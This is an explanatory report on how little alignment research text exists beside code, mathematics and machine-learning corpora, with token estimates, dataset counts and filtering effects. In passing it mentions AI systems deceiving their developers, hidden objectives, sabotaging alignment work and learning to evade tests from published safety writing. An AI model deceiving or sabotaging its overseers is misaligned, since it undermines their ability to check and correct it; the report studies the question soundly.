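# How little alignment research text there is beside code, mathematics and machine learning, and whether it matters

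## The claim that alignment research lacks training data

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers already give parts of their work to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and several AI companies plan to give them much more. Language models learn most of their abilities from text that people wrote, and people have written far less about alignment than about programming, mathematics or machine learning. Some researchers worry that this shortage will limit models' ability to do alignment research while the models keep improving at other technical work.

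### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each of which can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. *Tokens*, a page of notes on a Singapore government site, splits "She loves ice-cream" into five: "She", "loves", "ice", the hyphen and "cream". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The ratio varies with the model and the language.

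Training starts with a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that developers gather mostly from the internet, clean, and strip of duplicates. The model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the token that actually comes next becomes slightly more probable. Developers repeat this step across the whole corpus.

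Pretraining lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), called the cross-entropy loss, where xₜ is the token at position t. Each token in the corpus contributes one term, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the token a probability of one half and about 4.6 if the probability was one hundredth. A subject that made up one token in a million would therefore supply one term in a million, although hard-to-predict text supplies larger terms. Developers can raise a subject's share by repeating its text or by placing it in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining with a smaller and higher-quality data mix. The formula does not distinguish true passages from false ones, so a model lowers its loss on a mistaken essay by predicting the mistakes.

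Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then refine in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on a chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from people who compare or rate the attempts (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Automatic checks suit mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run a test.

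A developer training a model for a particular job needs good examples of the job, people who can recognise good work, or a reliable test. Much alignment research has no such test. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, list it with diplomacy and moral philosophy among the "fuzzy" tasks that nobody can verify easily and objectively. They study cases where only a small group of people can give good enough feedback, or where judging each output fully takes too long. A model in training produces attempts far faster than such a group can read them.

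### Empirical and conceptual alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. The term concerns a system's aims, so an aligned system can still be incompetent or do harm. Transformer's news feature *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the example of a system that is aligned with a ruthless scammer and runs a huge phishing attack. Capabilities research tries to make AI systems able to do more.

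The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides the field by how people judge the work. Researchers can run experiments on models to determine whether empirical alignment research holds up. Burns and colleagues (2023), for instance, tested whether a weak supervisor can bring out a stronger model's abilities, and Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models. A critic who doubts the interpretation of either study can derive a prediction and run another experiment. Carlsmith compares this work to biology or physics, with the advantage that experimenters can inspect and alter every part of what they study.

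Conceptual alignment research is work that people can, for now, judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) analysed how training might produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and how that goal could differ from the one its developers intended. Irving and colleagues (2018) proposed that AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, so that people could supervise work too hard for them to check unaided. Readers at the time had to assess both papers by their reasoning.

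Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can judge it, and that changes over time. Carlsmith says that the debate proposal would have counted as empirical if it had appeared when researchers could test it immediately. Einstein's theory of relativity, though original, is not conceptual by this definition, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Proofs are not conceptual either, since a mathematician can verify that a theorem about agents follows from a definition of "agent". Whether the definition captures what people mean by agency is still a matter for argument, however, and Carlsmith thinks that much of the value of formal alignment work currently lies in the definitions.

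Other writers draw the boundary between conceptual and experimental work differently. Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) counts the design of benchmarks and metrics as conceptual, although in practice it is closely tied to experimental work and is often the hardest part of it. The paper also adds a category of direct alignment work, which is engineering to make a particular system more aligned and includes preparing its training data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, to fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. It points out that work that looks crisp contains fuzzy decisions. Someone who automates red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) must still decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret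 what the model did. So if models are poor at conceptual work, they will also do some parts of their experiments poorly.

### Why laboratories want models to do this research

The main reason is speed. AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. Carlsmith fears that this loop will accelerate while the work of making the new systems safe still depends on people, who are slow and few. Those people would then run out of time unless the alignment problem turned out to be easy or developers held back.

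In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". According to Transformer, the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, argued that existing alignment methods rely on human supervision, and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team later collapsed, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic. He thinks it is much easier to build a model that does alignment research as well as people do, and that people can trust to do it, than to align a superhuman system directly. Carlsmith argues that it can't be harder, because an aligned superintelligence could do the research itself.

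Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, includes the hope that Claude will see itself as an exceptional alignment researcher. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, writing from the company's own research programme, are more guarded about the benefits. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they say that automation may speed up progress but that it is hard to measure whether it does. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, warn that automating alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments of safety even if no model sabotages the work.

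Given a description of an experiment, models can already write the code, run it and plot the results with some supervision. These steps resemble ordinary software work, for which training text is plentiful. The worry about scarce training data applies more to deciding what to study and interpreting the results.

### Carlsmith's worry about data

Carlsmith gives data scarcity as one of several reasons automating alignment research could fail even if the models are capable enough and are not working against their developers. He writes that alignment is a young field, without many examples of what developers are looking for or many experts who can give feedback. This shortage affects both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which depend on those examples and that feedback. He repeated the point in a talk at Anthropic the same month, *Video and transcript of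 talk on automating alignment*.

Carlsmith applies the point both to making models capable of alignment research and to eliciting it from models that are already capable. The difference affects how much data a developer would need. He counts a model as capable of a task if a small amount of training is enough to bring out the performance, so a modest set of good examples might be enough for elicitation, while a model that lacks the underlying ability would need much more.

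The worry takes up only a few lines of Carlsmith's long essay, which is mostly about the difficulty of evaluating research. He bases it on the age of the field and does not measure the shortage. Yet he calls it and the other resource problems "extremely serious", and says they worry him more than the idea that alignment research might be too hard to automate in principle. He thinks data scarcity is more pressing for alignment than for other safety work that AI might do, such as forecasting or computer security. He advises finding a way around it, but adds that the barrier "could prove more fundamental".

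Carlsmith's worry and related complaints by other researchers come to three separate claims, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

One version of the claim is that there is too little text. A subject's weight in pretraining is roughly proportional to the amount of text about it, so a small literature has little influence on the model, and some ideas may appear in only a handful of documents. Researchers can count the text, but it is harder to say whether the amount matters, because a model might need only a few clear explanations to learn an idea, and because alignment researchers also draw on programming, statistics and machine learning, where text is abundant. If the problem is volume, developers can write more, repeat existing text in training, or have models restate it as synthetic documents.

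More text would not help if the alignment literature is too unsettled to show what a right answer looks like. Someone learning to program can check a textbook example by running it, but a reader who finds two careful alignment essays with opposite conclusions has no way to look up which is right. Carlsmith observes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which raises the question of whose standard a model at the level of "top human experts" would have to meet. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, on a decade of argument over whether to believe Yudkowsky or another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano. Bowkis and colleagues add that alignment research could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect at any given moment, and that researchers may be unable to tell which.

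A model that trains on both essays learns to continue each as its author would. Feedback in post-training could favour one of them, but if the experts disagree, the result depends on which experts the developer hired. The problem is worst for conceptual work, which Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging. Empirical papers at least report results that other researchers can try to reproduce, even when the interpretation is disputed.

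*Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a forum post from around January 2023, makes the remaining claim, that published writing records finished conclusions and leaves out the work that led to them. Years of thought can go into a ten-page paper, but a model trained on the paper isn't trained on the false starts. The post recommends that alignment researchers save the edit histories of their documents, record their meetings and screens, and occasionally narrate their thinking as they work. A model could then train on a half-finished draft by predicting what its author would delete or insert next. The post acknowledges that constant recording is intrusive and that a leak could expose private conversations or sensitive research.

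Papers in all the sciences tend to leave out the process behind their results. The post's author knew of no field in which researchers were recording their work to train models, and mathematics papers omit dead ends just as alignment papers do. But developers can work around this more easily in mathematics and code. Since 2023 they have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and in those two fields an automatic check can reward the chains that end in a correct result. The model finds workable steps by trial and error, without a record of how a person did it. Where no such check exists, this training is a much weaker substitute for those records, so recordings of human researchers would be more valuable. Carlsmith treats it as an open question whether a model could learn to work like a given researcher from that person's output, without access to their thoughts.

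### Facts, dispositions and skill

A model might learn facts, dispositions and research skills from the alignment literature. The facts include what the debate proposal is and who objected to it. Dispositions are tendencies, such as admitting a mistake or resisting correction. Research skills include choosing a question worth the effort, designing an experiment that could answer it, and noticing the weak step in an argument.

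Anthropic makes a similar division in its constitution, where it attributes most unsafe or unhelpful behaviour to bad values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. Some training text is plainly about values. For *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, in order to change how Claude behaves when it faces dilemmas of its own. Such an experiment can show how much text it takes to shift a disposition, but it shows little about how much it takes to make a model a good researcher.

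The same document can also affect a model in more than one way. An essay on how an AI system might deceive its developers contains facts that a model needs to help prevent deception, but it also describes behaviour that the model could come to imitate. More alignment text might therefore improve a model's knowledge and harm its conduct, or improve both, depending on what the text contains.

Carlsmith worries about models' skill, which is harder to measure than their knowledge or behavior. An exam with an answer key can test whether a model knows the literature, and staged situations can test how it tends to behave. But someone has to read a model's conceptual research to judge whether it is good, and the field has few people who can.

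## How much alignment writing exists and how much reaches training corpora

Alignment researchers publish much of their work on forums and blogs, often beside posts on unrelated subjects. The measured size of the literature can change tenfold depending on which of these posts are counted. Developers may also train models on only part of what researchers have published, so training corpora could contain much less than the total.

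### The 2022 count

For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to collect all writing on alignment and gathered 6,062 documents: 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site where researchers discuss their work; 1,326 blog entries; 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv; 582 wiki pages; 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews; 420 newsletter summaries; 372 papers and reports from elsewhere; and 23 books.

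They selected papers strictly and most other material loosely. They extended a 2020 bibliography of papers with two other reading lists, the newsletter's recommendations and their own finds, and left out anything not about alignment. They judged each blog as a whole and took every entry from any that seemed relevant. This brought in 479 pages from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, but also 278 from Qualia Computing, a blog mostly about consciousness. They took everything from the Alignment Forum except event announcements.

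To see how the field divided, Kirchner and colleagues turned the title and abstract of each paper, or the opening paragraphs of each forum post, into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. An algorithm then sorted the documents into five clusters. The largest, alignment foundations (988 articles), covers work to settle the basic concepts. Value alignment (670) is about learning what people want and stopping AI systems from acting against it. Tool alignment (593) covers systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models, and agent alignment (567) covers systems that act in an environment. The fifth cluster was AI governance (383). The researchers chose the number of clusters partly by judgement and named each one after looking at its main authors and most common words.

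Theoretical articles on foundations, values and governance were more often on the Alignment Forum, while applied work on agents and tools was more often on arXiv. A few people wrote a large part of the theory, so a model that learned conceptual alignment research from this collection would learn it largely from them. Stuart Armstrong had 154 articles in the foundations cluster, and the next two authors had 95 and 94.

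Kirchner and colleagues reported a total of 89,240,129 tokens, or 53.6 million words. This is not the size of the alignment literature in 2022, because most of the 41,614 documents counted were included for comparison. The comparison documents include 28,252 posts from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that is closely linked to the Alignment Forum, 1,679 AI papers that the alignment papers cite, and 1,000 papers on quantum physics, which together make up about three-quarters of all the documents.

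Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell their 707 alignment papers from the AI papers those papers cite, ran it on arXiv's AI section, and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75 percent. The classifier reliably rejected quantum physics papers but was less accurate at separating alignment from neighbouring AI research, where it ranked a random alignment paper above a random cited paper about three times in four. Adding the classifier's selections multiplied the number of arXiv alignment papers by more than seven, so the count depends heavily on where one draws the line between alignment and other AI research.

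The total also probably leaves out most of the text of the roughly 8,000 papers in the dataset. If the LessWrong posts averaged about 1,320 words, as posts on the site did in 2026, they would account for 37 million of the 53.6 million words. That leaves about 1,200 words for each of the other 13,362 documents, which include books as well as the papers, and full papers are several times longer than that. Without LessWrong, the total is about 27 million tokens, still including the comparison papers, but that is a poor guide to how much alignment text existed.

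### Later counts

StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* grew out of the 2022 collection, and later projects have reused it. Its volunteer maintainers dropped the comparison papers and took only selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a related discussion site. They added recommended course readings, videos and more blogs. The dataset has 14,271 documents and takes up about 472 megabytes, including metadata such as titles, authors, summaries and bibliographies. Documents average about 33,000 bytes, four times the average in the 2022 collection, which is consistent with most of the papers being complete.

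The maintainers of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* warn anyone training a model on it that LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. In August 2024 the dataset's file history showed no new data for nine months, so the count of 14,271 documents dates from about 2023.

LessWrong has kept growing. A crawl of its public posts in May 2026 found 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. The average post had 1,324 words and the average comment 106, for a total of about 61 million words in posts and 96 million in comments. Many of the posts are unrelated to AI, such as "Does Big Business Hate Your Family?" and "What are objects that have made your life better?". More than 2,000 posts announce events.

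According to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), none of the forum's main subject tags covered more than 30 percent of posts in 2021. Posts about AI surged from April 2022, while the number on other subjects held steady, and the front page was often almost entirely about AI. Kirchner and colleagues gathered the 28,252 posts in the 2022 collection in March of that year, so almost all of them date from when AI was a minority interest. Some of the AI posts will also be news or forecasts rather than alignment research.

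The most ambitious recent count of AI safety papers is *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a former quantitative trader who was new to the field. The author asked Claude to find as many AI safety papers and lists of papers as it could, which produced about 350, and then collected every paper that cited at least three of them, about 8,000. Claude read and summarised roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety, and the database has since grown to nearly 4,000.

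This method favours papers close to the original 350 and misses most writing outside the citation system. One commenter noted that the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for work on the inner workings of neural networks. Another, who maintains the Alignment Research Dataset, said that its public copy was out of date and that collecting forum comments was still on the to-do list. The author thinks that most of the papers are not substantive and that academics wrote them mainly to build their careers. That is one newcomer's opinion, but if it is even partly right, the paper count overstates the amount of useful material.

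Using a different method, Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found 2,182 AI safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, 94 percent of which rely on automated metrics. Few of these papers are likely to be purely conceptual, so the recent growth in papers may have added little to the kind of writing Carlsmith worries about most.

### An estimate in tokens

None of these counts gives the current size of the alignment literature in tokens. The estimates below are this report's own calculations from the published figures, and some of their assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two.

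The 2022 collection had 351.8 million characters and 89.2 million tokens, or 3.94 characters per token, close to OpenAI's rule of thumb of four. At that ratio, the Alignment Research Dataset's 471.6 million bytes would be 119.7 million tokens. The true figure is lower, because the bytes include metadata and because some characters, such as mathematical symbols, take more than one byte. If the metadata and extra bytes make up a sixth of the total, the text has about 100 million tokens.

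For LessWrong, word counts give a better estimate of tokens than the length of the stored pages, since more than half of each stored post is formatting code. The 2022 collection had 1.67 tokens per word. At that rate, the 2026 crawl contains 101 million tokens of posts and 160 million of comments. Harley-ml's *lesswrong*, a dataset of 26,517 posts, has 96.4 million tokens by a direct count with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model. The two figures for posts are consistent if the posts missing from the smaller dataset are mostly short, at about 350 words each.

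The narrow estimate covers research papers and Alignment Forum posts. If an alignment paper with its appendices has 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, the 4,000 papers in the 2026 database have at most 80 million. The minimum is 20 million, which counts only half the papers because the database's author has a low opinion of the rest. The Alignment Forum had 2,138 posts in March 2022 and was gaining about 400 a year, so it probably has 4,000 to 6,000 now. At 2,200 to 3,600 tokens each, the averages from the two LessWrong datasets, they add 9 to 22 million. The narrow total is about 30 to 100 million tokens.

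**The middle definition** covers everything that a curator of alignment writing would collect, which adds books, blogs, transcripts, reports and selected posts from other forums. The Alignment Research Dataset had 100 to 120 million tokens in about 2023, and the literature has grown a lot since. LessWrong has about 1.6 times as many posts as in early 2022, and more than half of the safety papers that Silva counted appeared in 2025. If the whole collection is now 1.5 to 3 times as large, it has 150 to 360 million tokens.

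The **broad estimate** covers all the discussion around alignment, including comment threads, and comes to 200 to 900 million tokens. The lower figure is the bottom of the middle range plus a third of LessWrong's comments, on the assumption that about a third of them concern AI. The higher figure is the top of that range plus all of LessWrong, whatever the subject, and an equal amount for other forums.

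| Definition | Millions of tokens | Tokens per million in a corpus of 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 30–100 | 3–10 |
| Middle | 150–360 | 15–36 |
| Broad | 200–900 | 20–90 |

The last column is calculated as if the corpus contained every document exactly once. It also shows roughly how often a model would train on this writing.

These totals are small as training data for a language model but large for a human reader. Another dataset, *sfm supplemental alignment literature*, includes the book-length scenario *AI 2027*, at 55,231 tokens, and a full AI safety textbook, at 386,132. Even the low end of the narrow range equals nearly 80 textbooks of that length. There is less conceptual research. If most of it is on the Alignment Forum, it comes to 9 to 22 million tokens, or 20 to 60 textbooks. Conceptual papers and LessWrong posts that never appeared on the Alignment Forum would add to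 this, but probably not enough to change the order of magnitude.

The largest uncertainty is what counts as alignment writing. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether to include interpretability papers, which study how a model works internally, or a long comment that refutes the post above it. These choices would change the figures much more than a better tokenizer or a more recent crawl would.

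### From the web to a training corpus

Developers of the largest models now disclose little about their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether a given essay is in it. Earlier disclosures and open corpora show how text usually gets into training data. According to *Keeping content out of AI training datasets*, Meta trained its first LLaMA model partly on CCNet and C4, both derived from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Meta also named arXiv as a source.

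Alignment papers on arXiv can therefore reach a model in bulk, along with the rest of the scientific literature, while forum posts reach it only if web crawls collect them and developers' filters keep them. Theoretical work is more often on the forums, so it is less certain to reach a model.

The forums have mostly not tried to keep crawlers out. A site can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to avoid some or all of its pages. *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training* found that the files for the Alignment Forum, LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and several alignment organisations did not rule out AI scrapers. Much of this text is therefore probably in Common Crawl, but this doesn't show how much remains after cleaning.

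Cleaning removes most of the text a crawler collects. It reduced the English part of C4 from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. One filter drops any page containing a banned word, and without it C4 would have 198 billion tokens. An inspection of C4 found that this filter removed a disproportionate share of text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities, so filtering can reduce coverage of a subject without targeting it. The same could happen to alignment discussions. A LessWrong page has about 20 comments on average, and if the crawler captures them with the post, one banned word in any of them would remove the whole page.

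Duplicates, by contrast, can increase the amount of alignment text in a corpus. *What's in my big data* (2024), an inspection of ten open corpora, found that about half of the documents in one of them, RedPajama, were duplicates. Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong, and GreaterWrong mirrors both sites. Some authors also post the same essay on their own blogs. A developer could therefore train a model on several copies of a well-known alignment essay, though careful deduplication would leave only one.

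Nobody appears to have published a count of the alignment documents in a large training corpus. Searching an open corpus for the titles in the Alignment Research Dataset would be a reasonable start. The search would miss text that has lost its title, and the result might not hold for the private corpora used to train the leading models.

Some authors want their safety writing kept out of training data, because a misaligned model could use it to learn how researchers test and monitor models. *LessWrong feature request* proposes a box that authors could tick before publishing. The site would then hide a canary string in the post, a unique marker that developers can search for to filter out such pages, and ask crawlers to skip the post. It could also put the post behind a test that blocks automated visitors. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* goes further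 and suggests that developers could drop all of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and arXiv's machine-learning papers, though it allows for finer distinctions in practice.

It is unclear how much such requests would change. One reply to the feature request says AI companies basically ignore robots.txt files and canary strings. The proposal's author disagrees, and guesses that many companies try to filter out marked pages but sometimes fail. The author also concedes that models meant to help with safety might need some of this information, though developers could add it back in post-training. Even if a post stays out of the corpus, a model with a search tool can still read it on the web.

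### Common talk about AI and rare alignment research

Training corpora contain a lot of writing about AI, but only a very small part of it can be alignment research. The best evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues wanted to train a model on text with almost no discussion of AI. They built a blocklist to remove documents that discuss AI in general or portray an intelligent non-human being negatively. It flagged 9.30 percent of their pretraining data and 7.88 percent of their midtraining data.

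The blocklist removes any document that contains certain terms, including the names of AI companies, safety organisations and fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, and technical terms such as "large language model". Other terms count only in combination. For example, the blocklist removes a document that mentions a robot or an autonomous system if it also contains a word such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

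Tice and colleagues tuned the list on 529 documents they had labelled themselves. They wanted it to catch all 230 that showed AI systems or other intelligent beings in conflict with people, while removing less than a tenth of the training data. They accepted many false alarms to miss as few of these documents as possible, and they say the method is probably unsuitable for training commercial models.

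The false alarms limit the use of 9.30 percent as a measure of how much people write about AI. The filter most often removed documents because they mentioned an intelligent being alongside something negative, and the keywords that triggered it most often were mainly general machine-learning terms such as "neural networks". The flagged pages were mostly about science, software, biology and ecology, or military and government matters. The filter also removes any document containing certain terms, including "transformer", the name of the design behind most language models, so it may also have caught pages about electrical equipment.

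The examples that Tice and colleagues print are very different from alignment research. One is a news report about a meeting on military uses of AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Another is a podcast transcript in which the guest says that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species. A third warns developers against six types of AI. Such pages could affect a model's dispositions, but they would teach it almost no research skills.

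The pretraining corpus had 500 billion tokens, so the blocklist flagged about 46.5 billion. Even if the corpus had contained every document in the broad estimate, alignment discussion would have made up at most 2 percent of the flagged text. For the narrow estimate, the figure is about 0.2 percent. The real shares must be lower, because a corpus of this size holds only a fraction of the public web and would have lacked much of the alignment literature.

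## The volume of code, mathematics and machine-learning text

Code and mathematics are easier to measure than alignment writing, because several groups have built open training corpora for them and published the token counts. For machine learning, the best guide to the volume of text is the number of papers. For comparison, the narrow estimate for alignment text is 30 to 100 million tokens, the middle estimate is 150 to 360 million, and the broad estimate is 200 to 900 million.

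### Code

The largest open collection of source code is The Stack, now in its third version. BigCode, a research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built the second version from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that tries to preserve all source code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) explains that BigCode took the latest state of each project's main branch from the archive's September 2023 copy of GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share their projects. BigCode kept files with a permissive licence or no licence, then removed duplicates, machine-generated files and files that were mostly data. It kept an HTML file only if visible text made up at least a fifth of it, and the HTML in the collection shrank from 2,420 gigabytes to 99.

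BigCode trained its StarCoder 2 models on a set of more than 900 billion unique tokens that included this code. Some of the text came from discussions in GitHub issues and pull requests. Issues are threads in which users and developers work through a bug or a request. In a pull request, a programmer proposes a change, other people comment on it, and the programmer often revises it several times before it is added to the project. BigCode began with about 300 million pull requests and kept only those that reviewers had approved or merged. These records preserve part of the work behind finished code, including the mistakes. The 2023 forum post urged alignment researchers to create similar records by saving their drafts and recording their meetings, but programmers produce theirs in the course of working together.

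For the third version, Hugging Face crawled GitHub directly and finished in August 2025. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the crawler took one snapshot of each project and skipped binary files, files over 5 megabytes, and little-used copies of other people's projects. *The Stack v3* puts the full corpus at more than 110 terabytes, from 224 million projects. Where several files were nearly identical, the training set keeps only the one from the most popular project. It also leaves out low-quality files. The remaining code totals 15.9 terabytes, or about 4.9 trillion tokens.

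The first version's training set had roughly 200 billion tokens and the second's had 550 billion. The third's is about nine times as large as the second's. Only part of this growth is new code. While building the third version, the team discovered that a bug had removed more files from the second than intended. The third version contains no issues or pull requests, so it lacks the discussions that StarCoder 2 was trained on.

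A model can probably learn little from some of the 4.9 trillion tokens. The first few projects in the training set include a calculator, a navigation bar exercise and two portfolio websites. A stricter rule on licences also greatly reduces the total. *Common Corpus* (2025) draws on the first two versions of The Stack but keeps only permissively licensed files, which leaves 283 billion tokens.

The supply of code is still growing quickly, and models write much of the new code. *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, from Tom's Hardware, reports 7.4 billion commits, or saved changes, in September 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. AI agents started more than 40 percent of that month's pull requests. A commit can change a single character, so these figures can't be converted into token counts. It is also unclear how much a model could learn from code that other models wrote.

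### Mathematics

Mathematics makes up less than 1 percent of Common Crawl, the public web archive, so building a mathematical corpus starts with finding it. For *MegaMath*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched 99 snapshots of the archive. They extracted the text of each English page with a fast program and used a small classifier to pick out the pages that looked mathematical. After removing duplicates, they extracted the remaining pages again with a slower, more thorough tool and filtered them a second time. Ordinary extraction tools often delete equations, so they first converted the equations into LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use for typing.

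MegaMath contains 263.9 billion tokens of web text, 28.1 billion tokens of mathematical code from The Stack v2, 64.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, and 15.1 billion tokens from the best of the web pages, tidied up by a language model. The total of 371.6 billion therefore counts some material more than once.

For *Nemotron-CC-Math*, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) collected the addresses of pages in earlier mathematical datasets, including MegaMath, and retrieved about 230 million original pages from Common Crawl. They opened each page in Lynx, a text-only browser that preserves equations and the layout of code, and used a small language model to remove menus and write all the equations in LaTeX. A classifier then scored the pages on a five-point scale. Pages scoring 3 or more contain 133 billion tokens, and those scoring 4 or more contain 52 billion.

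The classifier came from FineMath, an earlier selection of Common Crawl pages with 34 billion tokens at the lower threshold and 9.6 billion at the higher. It selects for mathematical reasoning and material suited to middle-school and high-school students, so a good part of these corpora may be closer to schoolwork than to research.

The largest corpus did not produce the best model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues took a partly trained model with 8 billion weights and continued its training on 300 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from a single mathematical corpus. They repeated this with different mathematical corpora and tested each resulting model on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model scored 44.2 with Nemotron-CC-Math, 34.6 with FineMath and 31.6 with MegaMath's web text, which is nearly eight times the size of FineMath. But each run used 90 billion tokens of mathematics, 900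 times the upper end of the narrow alignment estimate, so the experiment can't show how far quality would make up for a shortage on that scale.

Later open corpora are not much larger than MegaMath, and they rely heavily on rewritten text. *K2-V2* (2025) combines MegaMath with four other collections, for a total of about 344 billion tokens after deduplication. This is less than the published size of MegaMath alone, which suggests that the open collections overlap. *UltraData-Math* (2026) has more than 290 billion tokens, including a web corpus of 170.5 billion and 88 billion tokens of text that its developers rewrote in several formats. *Limite 1B* (November 2026) reports assembling about 346 billion tokens for its model, at least a third of them synthetic.

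Rewriting also makes the totals harder to interpret, because the size of a rewritten corpus depends partly on how wordy the rewriting model is. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) used a model to refine MegaMath's web text, and about 176 billion tokens remained. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce another rewritten corpus, a successor to MegaMath, with a different language model. The new version had more documents than the original (83 million against 69 million) but fewer tokens (67.4 billion against 79.4 billion).

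Private collections can be larger. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematical models, on a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, according to Zhou and colleagues.

Developers who want more mathematical text can also check some of what a model writes by running code, which they could not do with a conceptual alignment essay. For the largest part of MegaMath's synthetic text, Zhou and colleagues had models combine explanations and equations with Python code, then kept the passages whose code ran and gave the expected output.

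### Machine-learning papers

According to *Article statistics for 2025*, arXiv received 136,823 new computer science papers in 2025, and authors in other fields cross-listed another 15,395 under computer science. MoClaw, a software vendor's blog, counts 114,888 AI papers that year across the categories for artificial intelligence, language, computer vision and machine learning. That would be 84 percent of new computer science papers, which is hard to believe unless MoClaw counted papers in several categories more than once. The machine-learning category alone had 46,004. The number of machine-learning papers in 2025 was therefore probably between 46,000 and 115,000, depending on how much of AI one includes.

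*Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026) lists 3,460 papers in the machine-learning category. In 2025, January accounted for only about 6 percent of the year's computer science papers. If the same pattern holds, the category will gain about 55,000 papers in 2026, or more if the January list was incomplete. MoClaw's wider group had 147,565 papers in the latest twelve months it covers.

MoClaw's annual count rose from 17,635 papers in 2018 to 6.5 times that in 2025. If it grew at a steady rate, those eight years add up to about 430,000 papers, and 2026 should bring the total to nearly 600,000. The machine-learning category alone would have about 230,000 of these if its share was always about 40 percent, as it was in 2025. If machine-learning papers are as long as assumed above for alignment papers, they contain between about 2 billion tokens (counting only that category, at 10,000 tokens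 per paper) and 12 billion (counting all the papers, at 20,000 each).

This estimate is rough for the research literature and far too low for all writing about machine learning. It leaves out papers from before 2018 or outside arXiv, as well as textbooks, tutorials, documentation and forum threads. It also leaves out most machine-learning code, which is in corpora such as The Stack.

### The ratios

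The table shows how many times larger each body of text is than each estimate of alignment research text. The ranges come from uncertainty in the alignment figures and, in the last row, also in the number and length of machine-learning papers.

| Text | Billions of tokens | Times the narrow estimate | Times the middle estimate | Times the broad estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: The Stack v3, training set | 4,900 | 49,000–160,000 | 14,000–33,000 | 5,400–25,000 |
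| Code and related text: StarCoder 2's training set | 900 | 9,000–30,000 | 2,500–6,000 | 1,000–4,500 |
| Code: permissively licensed files in *Common Corpus* | 283 | 2,800–9,400 | 790–1,900 | 310–1,400 |
| Mathematics: MegaMath | 372 | 3,700–12,000 | 1,000–2,500 | 410–1,900 |
| Mathematics: Nemotron-CC-Math | 133 | 1,300–4,400 | 370–890 | 150–670 |
| Mathematics: FineMath, lower threshold | 34 | 340–1,100 | 94–230 | 38–170 |
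| Machine-learning papers on arXiv | 2–12 | 20–400 | 6–80 | 2–60 |

The comparison overstates the relative amount of alignment text in one respect, because the code and mathematics figures cover only what remained after strict filtering, while the alignment estimates include almost everything, good or bad. FineMath's higher threshold removed more than two-thirds of the text that had passed the lower one. An equally strict filter would shrink the alignment literature as well.

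Differences in how models divide text into tokens matter much less. Code in The Stack v3 averages about 3.2 bytes per token, while English alignment writing averages a little under four characters per token. Measured in bytes instead of tokens, The Stack v3 would be about 40,000 times as large as 100 million tokens of alignment text, rather than 49,000 times.

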